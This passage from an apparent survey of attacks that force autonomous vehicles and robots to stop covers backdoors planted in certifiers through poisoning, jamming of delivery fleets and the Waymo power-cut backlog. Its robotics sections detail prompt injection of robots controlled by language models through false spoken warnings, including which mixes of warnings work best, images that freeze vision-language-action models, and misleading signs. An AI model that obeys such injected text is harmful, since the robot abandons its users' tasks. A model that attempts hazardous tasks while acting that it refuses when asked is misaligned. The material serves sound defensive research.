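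According to the paper, "detection against an attack that ignores the detector is weak evidence", because a better-informed attacker might evade detection. But an attacker who wants the vehicle to stop would have no reason to evade it. If a vehicle halts whenever its detector finds an altered image, improving the detector makes this attack more reliable.

All of these forced rejections took place on a computer. The attackers knew the network's internal values and could edit each pixel. A person beside a road can only change the scene, and the result depends on distance, angle and light. Sehwag and colleagues did fool traffic-sign classifiers with physical objects, but that was evasion rather than forced rejection. The experiments show that the detectors are fragile, but not that an outsider could use this to stop a vehicle.

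### A fallback planted during training

An attacker with access to the training process can set up rejections to trigger later. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) studied systems that use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input can change the classifier's answer. If the certifier finds no proof, the system discards the answer and switches to a fallback. They point out that such fallbacks "can be deliberately triggered by an adversary".

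The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden weakness that appears only when an image contains a specific mark. They added marked images with random labels to the training data, so the network never learned a stable answer for the mark. Adding poisoned images equal to 1 percent of the training data was enough to cut the share of marked images that the certifier could approve by up to 95 percentage points. Results on ordinary images barely changed, so the usual tests before release would probably not reveal the backdoor. Existing defences against backdoors had little or no effect.

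The average cost of handling an input in such a system is

c(total) = c(model) + a × c(fallback),

where a is the share of inputs that go to the fallback. Suppose the model takes 0.01 seconds and a human reviewer takes 10 seconds. If 1 percent of inputs need the reviewer, the average is 0.11 seconds. If an attacker raises this to 50 percent, the average is about 5 seconds, and the operator needs fifty times as many reviewers.

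In Lorenz and colleagues' driving example, a supplier plants the backdoor in software that reads traffic signs, and an inconspicuous sticker on a sign later forces the car to hand control to its driver. A passer-by could not plant the backdoor, but anyone who knew which sticker to use could trigger it. The experiments used images of digits and traffic signs and did not involve a vehicle.

### Who pays when a learner abstains

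Learning theorists study a similar problem in the abstract. They let a learner abstain (decline to answer) and ask how many mistakes and abstentions it must make when an adversary chooses some of its inputs.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved the first broad guarantee for inputs that an adversary can change without limit. Their learner receives labelled training examples and then a batch of unlabelled test examples, any of which the adversary may have replaced. It works in three steps:

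1. It trains a classifier on the training examples.
2. It searches for another classifier of the same type that gives the same answers on the training examples but different answers on many of the test examples.
3. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

If two rules fit the training data equally well but disagree about a new input, there is no way to tell from the data which is right. The learner makes few mistakes on the whole batch and rejects few normal inputs. Both rates shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of d/n, where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the possible rules are.

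The guarantee is much weaker for inputs that the adversary has replaced:

share of the batch rejected ≤ share of the original inputs rejected + share of inputs replaced.

If the learner would reject 1 percent of the original inputs and the adversary replaces 30 percent of them, the learner may reject as much as 31 percent of the batch. Goldwasser and colleagues count a rejection as false only if the adversary left the input unmodified, so they do not count rejections of the replaced 30 percent as errors.

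A moving vehicle cannot wait for a batch of inputs. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, therefore studied a learner that has to respond to each input as it arrives, while an adversary injects as many inputs as it likes. The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary injected. Its total error is

mistakes on all inputs + abstentions on normal inputs.

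Abstentions on injected inputs carry no penalty. If the learner knows the distribution of normal inputs, its error over T inputs grows only in proportion to d² log T. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved this to d log T. With d = 10 and a million inputs, the new bound allows at most 480 mistakes and, on average, no more than two abstentions on normal inputs.

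These are impressive guarantees, but they don't limit forced fallbacks. If the adversary injects half a million of the million inputs, the learner can abstain on all of them and still be counted as making no errors. A vehicle that stops whenever it abstains would then have half a million occasions to stop, which would burden its passengers and operator. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hands over to its driver in unfamiliar weather. That is a small burden for the driver, but a robotaxi has no driver to take over.

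The theorists have a good reason not to penalize these abstentions. An adversary can keep supplying inputs that the learner has no way to classify, and if each one counted against the learner whether it guessed wrong or abstained, no useful guarantee would be possible. The assumption also suits some machines, such as Blanchard and colleagues' example of a computer processor that saves time by guessing which instructions will come next. When it abstains, it waits for the answer, as a processor without this feature always does. A stopped taxi is much worse than an ordinary one, so the assumption is a poor fit for vehicles that abstain by stopping.

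A fixed penalty for every abstention would be more realistic, because the learner's total penalty could then grow with every input the adversary injects, as an operator's losses do. Blanchard and colleagues note that Kalai and Kanade have analysed this version for learners that see their test inputs in advance.

The guarantees weaken further if the learner doesn't know the distribution of normal inputs, as is usual on a street. Yu and Blanchard (2026) proved in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that mistakes and needless abstentions then trade off against each other, even for the simplest rules. Ignoring constant factors, a learner that makes only about 30 mistakes in a million inputs may have to abstain on about 30,000 normal ones. If it balances the two, it may have about 1,000 of each. No algorithm can avoid this trade-off, which resembles the choice of threshold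 in the delivery robot. In this setting, the adversary can also cause abstentions on normal inputs.

### Continuing without the compromised sensor

If a vehicle can identify the compromised sensor when its detector raises an alarm, it can ignore that sensor and continue with the others instead of stopping. This matters most for drones. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) point out that a drone that lands in response to an alarm may come down somewhere dangerous or be captured by the attacker.

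Many earlier recovery methods stopped using every sensor after an alarm and steered by the vehicle's recent history alone. Dash and colleagues tested a leading method of this type on a drone while attacking two of its five sensors. During take-off, the drone wrongly calculated that it was still below its target height of 10 m and climbed to 18 m. During a second attack, it took about 20 seconds longer to land and came down 15 m from its destination. The three sensors that were not attacked could have helped, but the method had switched them off too.

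Their own system, DeLorean, adds a diagnosis after an existing detector raises an alarm. It checks which of the vehicle's estimates, such as position, speed and rotation, have unusually large errors, works back to the sensors most likely to have caused them, and removes only those sensors. It then reconstructs the missing information from records made before the attack and combines it with readings from the remaining sensors. Because an attack can begin well before the alarm, DeLorean also estimates how long one could have gone unnoticed, so it can avoid using corrupted records.

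The researchers tested DeLorean on four real and two simulated vehicles, including drones and ground rovers. It recovered the vehicles from attacks on several sensors in 93 percent of cases. Its diagnosis identified 96 percent of the attacked sensors and wrongly flagged unaffected ones 5 percent of the time. Compared with the method that treats every sensor as compromised, DeLorean reduced deviations from the planned path by more than half and delays by a factor of 2.5.

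Diagnosis also reduces false alarms. If it finds no compromised sensor, the vehicle carries on normally, and the detector and the diagnosis are unlikely to make the same mistake together. DeLorean started needless recoveries only a quarter as often as systems with other diagnosis methods. Diagnosis would not prevent a deliberate alarm, since it would correctly find the spoofed sensor, but the attacker would cause a small detour instead of a landing.

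An earlier system, PID-Piper, recovers without a diagnosis. During an attack, it uses machine learning and a model of the vehicle's normal behavior to calculate suitable motor commands. According to Dash and colleagues, it tolerates an attack on one sensor but not on several at once, because the error in its model then grows too large.

DeLorean's results apply to narrower conditions than city driving. Dash and colleagues assume a path without obstacles, a starting point free of attacks and an attacker who cannot control conditions such as wind. A robotaxi can still find its position with lidar and a map after excluding a spoofed satellite receiver, but it may be unable to detect a pedestrian in the dark after excluding its lidar. Recovery is therefore more promising for sensors that measure the vehicle's own position and movement than for those that detect what is around it.

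A rover that loses its satellite position can estimate its progress from its wheels, but this estimate becomes less accurate with time. If the wheels overstate its speed by 5 percent and it travels at 2 m per second, its position is wrong by 3 m after 30 seconds and by 30 m after five minutes. The rover eventually has to stop, so an attacker who can keep up the interference for long enough still forces a fallback. A brief or moving source of interference may not force one, because the rover can correct its position as soon as the signal returns.

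## Stopping robots controlled by language models

An attacker has to falsify a measurement to stop that rover, but a few spoken words may be enough to stop a robot that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to select its actions.

### How speech and signs reach the controller

Robots controlled by language models have two common designs. In one, the planner is a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. It receives a camera image, the user's request and a record of recent events, and selects the next action from a list. Ordinary software then moves the motors. In the other, a vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction directly into movements. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms* that such end-to-end models now drive the high-level behaviour of robots.

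People talk to these robots, so a microphone picks up nearby speech and a speech recogniser turns it into text. That text enters the model's input alongside the maker's rules and the user's request. Written text can enter in a similar way. In an example from *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), the robot's perception software reads a printed notice on a counter and adds it to its description of the scene. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) assumes that any channel supplying data to the model can carry an attack.

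In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to weak separation between the maker's rules and the rest of the input. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed in *CHAI* that prompt injection can affect physical machines. They used misleading signs to steer several vision-language systems, including one on a real robotic vehicle.

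An attacker may find it easier to stop a robot than to steer it, because the attacker's words don't have to conflict with the maker's rules. A robot should stop when someone shouts that a hand is in the way, and it can't tell from the words alone whether that is true.

### False warnings in simulated homes

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) measured how often false warnings work. Wan and colleagues coined the term "semantic denial of service" for driving software in 2022, and Steinberg and Gal apply it to robots.

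In each trial, a model controlled a simulated household robot at one moment of a task, such as fetching a baby's bottle. The model received a computer-generated picture of a room, the conversation so far, the request and a transcript of nearby speech. It chose one of 25 actions, which included picking something up, alerting a person, acknowledging a message and stopping. The researchers added a short warning to the transcript and recorded what the model did. Eight of the 15 warnings told the robot to stop, including three in Chinese, and the other seven described a hazard such as a gas leak.

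The researchers tested four models: Google's Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, OpenGVLab's InternVL3.5-38B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. They ran each model with seven versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a maker gives the model. One version treated the audio as trustworthy, and each of the other six contained a defence. The researchers also varied how the user's request arrived: in the same transcript as nearby speech, in that transcript with speakers labelled as verified or unknown, or through a separate text channel.

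With no defence, the five most effective false warnings made the robot stop in 67.6 percent of trials on average, with rates from 45 percent for InternVL to 84 percent for Qwen. Across all the false warnings, the undefended models stopped in 9.6 to 40.4 percent of trials. Without a false warning, they stopped in fewer than 0.5 percent of trials, so the warnings clearly caused the stops.

Commands to stop worked much better than descriptions of hazards. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models partly check a described hazard against the picture. Over all prompts, a claim that the motor was overheating, which a picture couldn't disprove, caused a stop in 10.9 percent of trials, compared with 2.4 percent for a claim about spilled liquid. Such checking can't be the whole explanation, because a claim about a gas leak, which is also invisible, caused a stop in only 3.8 percent.

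The models often reacted to the gas leak phrase in other ways, such as alerting a person. When the researchers counted these reactions too, it was the most disruptive phrase in the arrangement with a single unlabelled transcript, at 59 percent. Alerting someone is a sensible response to a gas leak, but the robot still isn't doing its task.

Sending the user's request through a separate text channel reduced stops. Across all phrases and prompts, the stop rate was 2.2 to 3.9 percent, depending on the model, compared with 4.9 to 14.0 percent in the other two arrangements. Steinberg and Gal conclude that models give extra authority to text marked as audio. But by their description, the false warning is marked as audio in all three arrangements, so the improvement may come from separating the user's request from the warning. Labelling the speakers cut InternVL's stop rate from 11.8 to 4.9 percent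 but slightly increased the rates for Gemini and Qwen.

The models stopped more often when false warnings were repeated, whereas people tend to start ignoring repeated false alarms. In four-turn conversations, the undefended Qwen stopped on 87.0 percent of the turns with a warning, compared with 28.2 percent at isolated moments. InternVL's rate rose from 17.6 to 78.2 percent. The model's earlier remarks about safety stayed in the conversation and apparently made another stop more likely.

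All of this took place in simulation, and the researchers typed the warnings into the transcript. A real microphone might miss or garble some of them. *RIPA* (2026) included a real speech recogniser, and commands in synthetic speech still changed a robot's actions, although the aim was to redirect the robot rather than stop it. The four models were also among their makers' smaller ones, and stronger models have appeared since, so the exact rates may not apply to larger or newer models.

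### Why varied warnings work better than repeated ones

Steinberg and Gal also put two or three warnings into the transcript, using six of the stronger phrases. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model stopped.

| Warnings | Gemini | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2 | 64.6 | 38.3 | 70.0 |
| The same one twice | 75.0 | 69.4 | 35.8 | 45.8 |
| Two different ones | 77.5 | 96.7 | 65.8 | 90.0 |
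| The same one three times | 80.0 | 59.4 | 29.2 | 43.3 |
| Three different ones | 98.3 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 90.0 |

Varied warnings caused more stops than repeated ones in every model, and repetition sometimes lowered the stop rate. The researchers attribute this to the models treating different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. Engineers design safety systems to treat agreement between sensors the same way, because two sensors rarely fail in the same way at once. Here the agreement isn't evidence of an emergency, because the warnings come from one attacker, but the transcript doesn't show that.

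A simpler explanation is that two different phrases give the attacker two chances to hit one that works. A rough calculation favours the researchers' account. On their own, hazard descriptions caused a stop in 5.2 percent of trials and commands to stop in 19.5 percent. If two phrases acted independently, a description plus a command would cause a stop in

1 − (1 − 0.052) × (1 − 0.195) ≈ 24 percent

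of trials, and two different commands would do so in 35 percent. The observed rates were 31 and 28 percent. Mixing the two kinds of warning therefore had more effect than their separate strengths predict, and combining two commands had less.

The models' written reasoning also supports Steinberg and Gal's explanation, which they present as a hypothesis. When a model stopped after two different warnings, it mentioned at least two kinds of signal in 63.0 percent of cases, compared with 46.1 percent after a repeated warning. However, a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its choice.

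### Defences that also suppress real warnings

The six defensive prompts told the models to be more careful with audio. The table gives the results for the five strongest phrases as percentages of trials. "Disruption" counts false alerts and needless acknowledgements as well as hard stops.

| Instruction | Hard stops, average | Disruption, average | Hard stops, Qwen | Disruption, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
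| None (audio trusted) | 67.6 | 72.1 | 84 | 96 |
| Obey only registered voices | 57.8 | 69.5 | 94 | 100 |
| Check warnings against the camera | 30.6 | 49.7 | 28 | 86 |
| Slow down and ask, but don't stop | 24.2 | 53.0 | 45 | 100 |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0 | 42.3 | 28 | 100 |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7 | 40.9 | 10 | 98 |
| Require three warnings in five seconds | 9.1 | 40.9 | 6 | 87 |

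Several of these instructions greatly reduced hard stops, but Steinberg and Gal report that all of those also suppressed responses to real hazards. When they told the four models to distrust all audio, each responded to fewer than 7 percent of real hazards. GPT-5-Nano, which resisted the attack best under this prompt, responded to 0.6 percent.

The conflict follows from the input. Let s be the probability that the model stops when it receives a particular warning, picture and request. If a false warning produces exactly the same input as a true one, then

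P(stop | warning true) = P(stop | warning false) = s.

A prompt can raise or lower s, but it changes both probabilities together. The robot can do better only if something else in its input differs between the two cases.

The camera sometimes provides that difference, but it can't show a gas leak or a person behind the robot. Telling InternVL to check the picture actually raised its rate of hard stops from 45 to 71 percent. The instruction about registered voices failed because the model can't identify a voice from the text it receives.

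Prompts also changed the form of the disruption. When told to distrust all audio, Qwen made a hard stop in only 10 percent of trials but chose some disruptive action in 98 percent. In 88 percent, it acknowledged the warning, typically adding that it would not act on it. Each acknowledgement takes the place of a useful action, so if warnings keep coming, the robot can spend most of its time replying to them. An operator who counts only stops would miss most of this disruption.

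The 98 percent figure overstates what the attacker achieved, because Qwen also acknowledged things needlessly when nobody was attacking it. The attack's own contribution is

net disruption = disruption with the attack − disruption without it.

Steinberg and Gal report a net effect of 31.5 percentage points for this prompt, which implies that Qwen was already unproductive in 66.5 percent of trials. Elsewhere they report lower baselines for the same model (9.8 to 59.8 percent in one place and 5 to 25 percent in another), so the true net effect may be larger.

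Even a 31.5-point loss is severe. Baseline disruption was 66.5 percent, so the robot chose useful actions in 33.5 percent of trials without the attack. With the attack, it did so in 2 percent, which means the attack eliminated about 94 percent of its useful actions. InternVL gives clearer evidence of the attack's effect because its baseline disruption was close to zero. Under the same prompt, its disruption was 34 percent, nearly all of it due to the attack.

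### A model without its safety training

Steinberg and Gal found that removing a model's safety behaviour did not make it stop less often. They tested a version of Qwen whose developers had edited its weights to remove that behaviour. Across all phrases and prompts, it stopped in 14.5 percent of trials, compared with 13.8 percent for the original. The stopping must therefore come at least partly from something other than safety training, and they attribute it to the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

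The edited model was also a much worse robot controller. It chose disruptive actions in 65 to 95 percent of trials without an attack. Its net disruption was small under most defensive prompts, but only because it already chose disruptive actions so often when it wasn't attacked. Its rate of response to genuine hazards fell from 1.6 percent in the original model to zero.

The test covers one model family and one kind of edit. The editing method comes from research on how models refuse harmful requests, and refusing may depend on different parts of the network than stopping at a warning does. The result shows that removing refusals doesn't fix this weakness, but safety training may still contribute to it in ways the edit didn't change.

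### Images that make a robot do nothing

A vision-language-action model can freeze without warning. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) slightly altered camera images so that the model's output made the robot do nothing. For SpatialVLA and π0, this output was the marker that normally ends a sequence of actions. The third model, OpenVLA, has an explicit "do nothing" output.

The difficulty for the attacker is that the image has to work whatever the user asks for. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for an altered image x′ that solves

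min over x′ of [max over p′ of L(x′, p′)],

where no pixel may differ from the original by more than a small limit. Here p′ stands for the possible wordings of the instructions, and L is a penalty that is low when the model is likely to give the stop output. The inner step finds wordings that make the robot hardest to freeze, and the outer step looks for an image that freezes it even then.

The researchers tested the images on four sets of simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with instructions they had not used to make the images. Each pixel could change by at most 4/255 of its range, or about 1.6 percent. The attack success rate averaged 73.3 percent for SpatialVLA, 95.4 percent for OpenVLA and 59.8 percent for π0, or 76.2 percent overall. Random changes of the same size almost never froze SpatialVLA or π0, and froze OpenVLA in 8.3 percent of cases.

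Most of the success came from using many instructions when making the image. An image made for one instruction worked on only 2.5 to 20.1 percent of new instructions, depending on the model. Using 20 varied instructions from a language model raised the rates to between 49.1 and 93.4 percent. The search for the hardest wordings then added 2 to 11 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues argue that a freeze lasts longer than a wrong movement. An arm that moves wrongly may move its camera too, and the new view can stop the altered image from working. A frozen robot keeps the same view, like the car that stopped in front of a mirror. The freeze may also go unnoticed, because a robot also stands still when it has finished its task.

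The attacker needs full access to the model's internal values and must alter the digital image before the model receives it. Wang and colleagues tested the attack only on simulation benchmarks, so the study doesn't show that an outsider could freeze a working robot by placing something in the room.

Physical tests have since come closer to that, although the robots failed their tasks rather than freezing. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), printed patches made a real robot fail all three runs of each of three tasks. The attackers designed the patches on other models, without access to the robot's own. According to the paper, attacks are harder on real robots because smoothing of the arm's path and mechanical redundancy can absorb some wrong decisions. *ExecGap* (2026) used patches to push real robots towards movements that are hard for them to carry out.

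### Two ways to reach the same standstill

The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) groups false warnings and freezing images as "denial of action", separate from attacks that slow a model down by making it compute more. False warnings and freezing images still need different defences.

A false warning works because the model responds to its meaning. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, and the same phrase can affect several models. The freezing image works through tiny changes to its pixels instead. A person would see an ordinary kitchen, but the changes alter the model's calculations so that it gives the stop output.

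A model can ignore imperceptible changes to an image without losing useful information. Better training or image filtering could therefore reduce freezing without making the robot less responsive to danger, much as a better anomaly detector should accept an imperceptibly altered stop sign. Ignoring spoken warnings, however, would make the robot less safe.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes a check suited to image attacks. A robot's joint sensors measure where its arm is, and altering the image doesn't change those measurements. If the arm position the model infers from the image differs from the measured one, someone may have manipulated the image. However, joint sensors can't confirm or disprove a shouted warning.

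### Written signs pose the same problem

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, studied the conflict between obeying and ignoring written text that a robot sees. A robot should obey a note about wet paint and ignore an irrelevant poster, but it sees both through the same camera. In one demonstration, a robot arm using OpenAI's GPT-4o refused a harmless request and raised a false safety alert because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". In another, it ignored a handwritten warning that the paint on a toy was wet.

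Chang and colleagues found that filtering out all instructions embedded in an image blocked the helpful ones as well as the misleading ones. Their alternative calls the model three times. The first call lists the text and symbols in the image, the second decides whether they are helpful or misleading, and the third plans the action. With GPT-4o, this kept the success rate of misleading text below 6 percent and preserved more than 80 percent of helpful instructions.

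Those percentages come from picture-editing software, where a helpful instruction might be a copyright notice. The three-step system handled both robot-arm cases correctly, but these were demonstrations without trial counts. Its three calls also take longer than one, which matters if a warning is urgent.

The misleading text in this study was often easy to recognise. For example, it told the robot to drop what it was holding or to describe its surroundings. Steinberg and Gal used warnings that would have been worth obeying if true. A false note about wet paint would probably pass Chang and colleagues' second step, because nothing in its wording or setting would show that it was false.

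### Checking warnings outside the model

Steinberg and Gal therefore recommend against relying on the language model alone to determine whether a spoken warning is genuine. They suggest recognising voices before speech is converted to text, using hardware that can stop the robot independently, and adding a separate classifier for safety messages, but they did not test any of these measures. The later surveys and defence papers discussed here cite their experiment but do not repeat it.

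Each suggestion would help with some warnings. Voice recognition could let a robot obey only its registered users, but the robot would then ignore a visitor who sees a child in danger, and an attacker might play back a recording of a user. A stop button needs no voice recognition, but someone has to reach it. A robot with the right sensor could easily check some claims. An ordinary motor thermometer could disprove the warning about an overheating motor, which the models in the experiment had no way to check.

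A stranger's warning about something the robot can't measure remains difficult to handle. A maker may decide to accept stop commands from anyone, as some railways do with radio signals, and tolerate the false ones.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) presents a more general check. The user approves a mission with a digital signature, and the system labels each piece of information with its source. Speech from the surroundings can inform the model's plan but cannot change the mission. A gate outside the model compares every proposed action with the signed mission, and a second gate checks whether the action is safe. In a preliminary test with two models, false instructions led the models to propose an unauthorised action in 109 of 240 trials, and the first gate rejected all 109.

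This is good evidence against hijacking but weaker evidence against denial of service. If the gate rejects the model's proposal to stop, the robot still has nothing useful to do. A better measure would be the share of missions the robot completes under attack, together with its response to genuine warnings. Chepuri and Srivastava recognise the distinction and propose measuring useful task completion separately. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) raises the related concern that a monitor placed after the model may detect an attack only once the robot has lost service.

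Asking the model a separate question may also help. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model controlling a real robot arm attempted all 15 hazardous tasks it received and completed four. When the researchers showed the same model the same camera images and asked about the task before the first movement, it declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless control tasks. While controlling the arm, it mentioned the possible harm in only three of 464 calls and wrote mostly about grasping and joint movements. The hazards were part of the user's own request, so the study doesn't show whether a model asked separately could tell a true shout from a false one.

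## Recovery time and attacks on a whole fleet

Whether a shout, a mirror or a cone stops a machine, a stop that ends within seconds does little harm. The damage depends on how often stops occur and how long recovery takes. If a vehicle stops f times per hour of working time and each recovery takes r hours, then

availability = 1 / (1 + f × r).

Replacing 1/U with f turns the earlier availability formula, U / (U + R), into 1 / (1 + fR). Suppose a robotaxi normally needs rescuing 0.02 times an hour, or once in 50 hours, and recovery takes 15 minutes. Its availability is 1 / (1 + 0.02 × 0.25), or 99.5 percent. If someone forces one extra stop an hour, f rises to 1.02 and availability falls to about 80 percent.

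| Recovery time | Availability at 0.02 stops an hour | Availability at 1.02 stops an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99.8% | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 99.5% | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 98% | 50% |

Recovery time matters a great deal when an attacker is causing the stops. It is the part of the formula that the operator controls, and halving it has the same effect as halving the number of stops. A company that plans only for accidental stops has little reason to pay for faster rescue, because slow recovery from those costs it very little.

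### When crews fall behind

Recovery time is fixed in the formula, but in practice it grows when many vehicles need help. Five crews that each clear four vehicles an hour can handle 20 stops an hour. At 30 stops an hour, the queue grows by ten vehicles every hour. After three hours, 30 vehicles are waiting, and the last in line will wait an hour and a half for a crew.

Waits become long even below the limit because stops come in clusters. In the standard queueing model, where stops occur at random and some take much longer to clear than others, the average wait for one of the five crews is under a minute at 10 stops an hour, about 8 minutes at 16 and about 53 minutes at 19. A fleet of 800 cars that each stop 0.02 times an hour produces 16 stops an hour. An attacker who forces three more could therefore raise the average wait to about 53 minutes and delay the rescue of every stranded car,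 including those the attacker never touched.

That queue would take days to build up, and a competent operator would add crews in the meantime. But if 100 vehicles stop at once, the operator has no time to add crews, and the same five need five hours to clear them.

### A game between attackers and couriers

Shah and Nagaraja asked how few attackers could disrupt deliveries across a whole city. They modelled this as a game on a road map. Driverless couriers leave a warehouse, visit a list of addresses and return. An attacker places jamming units on chosen roads, and every courier that passes one stops for ten minutes until a recovery vehicle moves it out of range. The attacker wants to make as many deliveries late as possible. Both sides may change strategy after each round.

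The attacker knows the map and the traffic but not the couriers' schedules, so the problem is to find roads that many couriers will use. One measure of this is a road's betweenness, the share of shortest routes that include it. For a road e,

betweenness(e) = average over all pairs of addresses of (shortest routes that use e) / (all shortest routes).

In a town with ten addresses on each side of a river and a single bridge, 100 of the 190 possible pairs of addresses are on opposite banks. The bridge therefore has a betweenness of about 53 percent, compared with almost zero for a residential cul-de-sac.

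Shah and Nagaraja tested nine ways for an attacker to choose roads, including at random, against three ways for couriers to choose routes. Couriers could take the shortest route, avoid the most central roads, or use a randomised method called Mixnet routing, named after networks that hide the path of an anonymous message. With Mixnet routing, each courier gives every road a secret random score between 0 and 1 and takes the route with the lowest total. Two couriers making the same trip may therefore take different roads, and the attacker cannot predict either route.

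For London, the researchers used a courier company's records of half a million deliveries over eight weeks in 2007. A working day lasted about 11 hours, and customers allowed an average window of 2.2 hours for each delivery. The researchers gave the attacker 30 units because late deliveries rose sharply between 10 and 30 units.

When the couriers took the shortest routes, the attacker made about 70 percent of deliveries late by placing units on the roads with the highest betweenness. No deliveries were late after the couriers switched to Mixnet's random routes. But random routes still have to pass between districts, often over a small number of connecting roads, which an algorithm called Botgrep can find. When the attacker moved units to those roads, some deliveries were late again.

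According to Shah and Nagaraja, this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Their description of the London results is inconsistent, however. In one passage, avoiding central roads leads to fewer late deliveries against Botgrep than Mixnet does, which would mean that the couriers could gain by switching. In another, Mixnet is the better of the two. Severe delays made up 30 percent of late deliveries under Mixnet, compared with 36 percent when couriers avoided central roads and 46 percent when they took the shortest routes.

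The Beijing data covered 75 million deliveries by 30,000 couriers, with windows of only about half an hour. In this data, as few as eight units caused significant disruption. The researchers again found an equilibrium between Mixnet and an attack on the connections between districts.

For eight other cities, the researchers combined real maps with artificial schedules based on the London data. Several of these cities had no stable pair of strategies. In Edinburgh, Mixnet defeated the betweenness attack, but about 70 percent of deliveries were late when the attacker switched to roads around well-connected junctions. That attack had barely affected couriers on the shortest routes, so the couriers would return to those routes, and the attacker would then return to betweenness. When strategies cycle like this, each side does best by mixing its strategies unpredictably.

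The street plan also affected how many deliveries were late. Couriers on the shortest routes were late with 80 to 100 percent of them in most cities, but with about 60 percent in Chicago, where the grid offers many alternatives to any one road.

### The price of taking a longer way round

Randomised routing adds time to tours even when it works. In London, Mixnet tours took only slightly longer under the betweenness attack than with no attack, so most of the extra time came from the indirect routes. Against Botgrep, Mixnet tours took about as long as shortest-route tours did under the betweenness attack, so couriers worked as many hours even though their deliveries were more punctual. Avoiding central roads was worse, with a longest tour of around 24 hours.

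An operator could instead promise longer delivery windows. Shah and Nagaraja estimate that customers in London would have to accept windows about 5.5 hours longer to cut late deliveries from about 75 to 10 percent without changing routes. In Beijing, a very high share of deliveries were still late even with windows three and a half times as long.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The records come from human couriers rather than driverless vehicles. Jamming always works in the model, although real sensors differ in how easily an attacker can blind them. Every stop in the model lasts ten minutes, regardless of how many other vehicles are waiting. If each of the 30 units stopped six vehicles an hour, they would cause 180 stops an hour, nine times what the five crews in the earlier example could clear.

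The model also leaves out congestion, which would delay the couriers further. The researchers therefore describe their results as a lower bound on the attacker's success, but other assumptions favour the attacker. In Beijing, the betweenness attack lengthened the average tour from about 4 hours to about 11. If each ambush takes ten minutes, a courier is ambushed about 42 times per tour. The couriers in the model belong to different companies and don't know which roads are dangerous, so they keep driving into the same ambushes. A single company that tracks its own cars would notice the pattern after a few ambushes, send its other cars round those roads and call the police.

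Shah and Nagaraja estimate that the equipment for the attack would cost roughly £250,000, excluding the vehicles to carry it, and call this only a rough check. That would be a large sum for a protest group but a small one for a criminal organisation or a hostile state. The study is best read as evidence that a few well-placed attackers can do much more damage than the same number placed at random, and is weaker evidence for the exact percentages.

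### The San Francisco power cut

There is no public record of an attacker stopping a whole fleet, but fleets have stalled by accident when something affected many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many of the city's traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Some also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was small.

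The crew calculation applies to remote assistants too. Suppose 30 assistants each need two minutes per request, so together they can answer 900 an hour. If 800 cars each request help once every two hours, they send 400 requests an hour, and the assistants are idle more than half the time. If a traffic-light outage makes each car request help twice an hour, the cars send 1,600 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 700 an hour. Each car still handles most junctions by itself, but a growing number of cars are stuck waiting for help.

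Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo noted that the count includes some ordinary traffic delays. In more than 96 percent of cases, the car eventually continued by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported at least 63 retrievals. Its summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

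Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, which is needed to calculate availability. They would total 53 vehicle-hours at two minutes each, or 266 at ten minutes each. At a hearing in March 2026, the company also declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car.

Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and the cars coped at first. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55. Reports to the city still peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., because refusing new passengers doesn't move cars that are already stuck. The power cut also affected Waymo's depots and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mobile phone networks.

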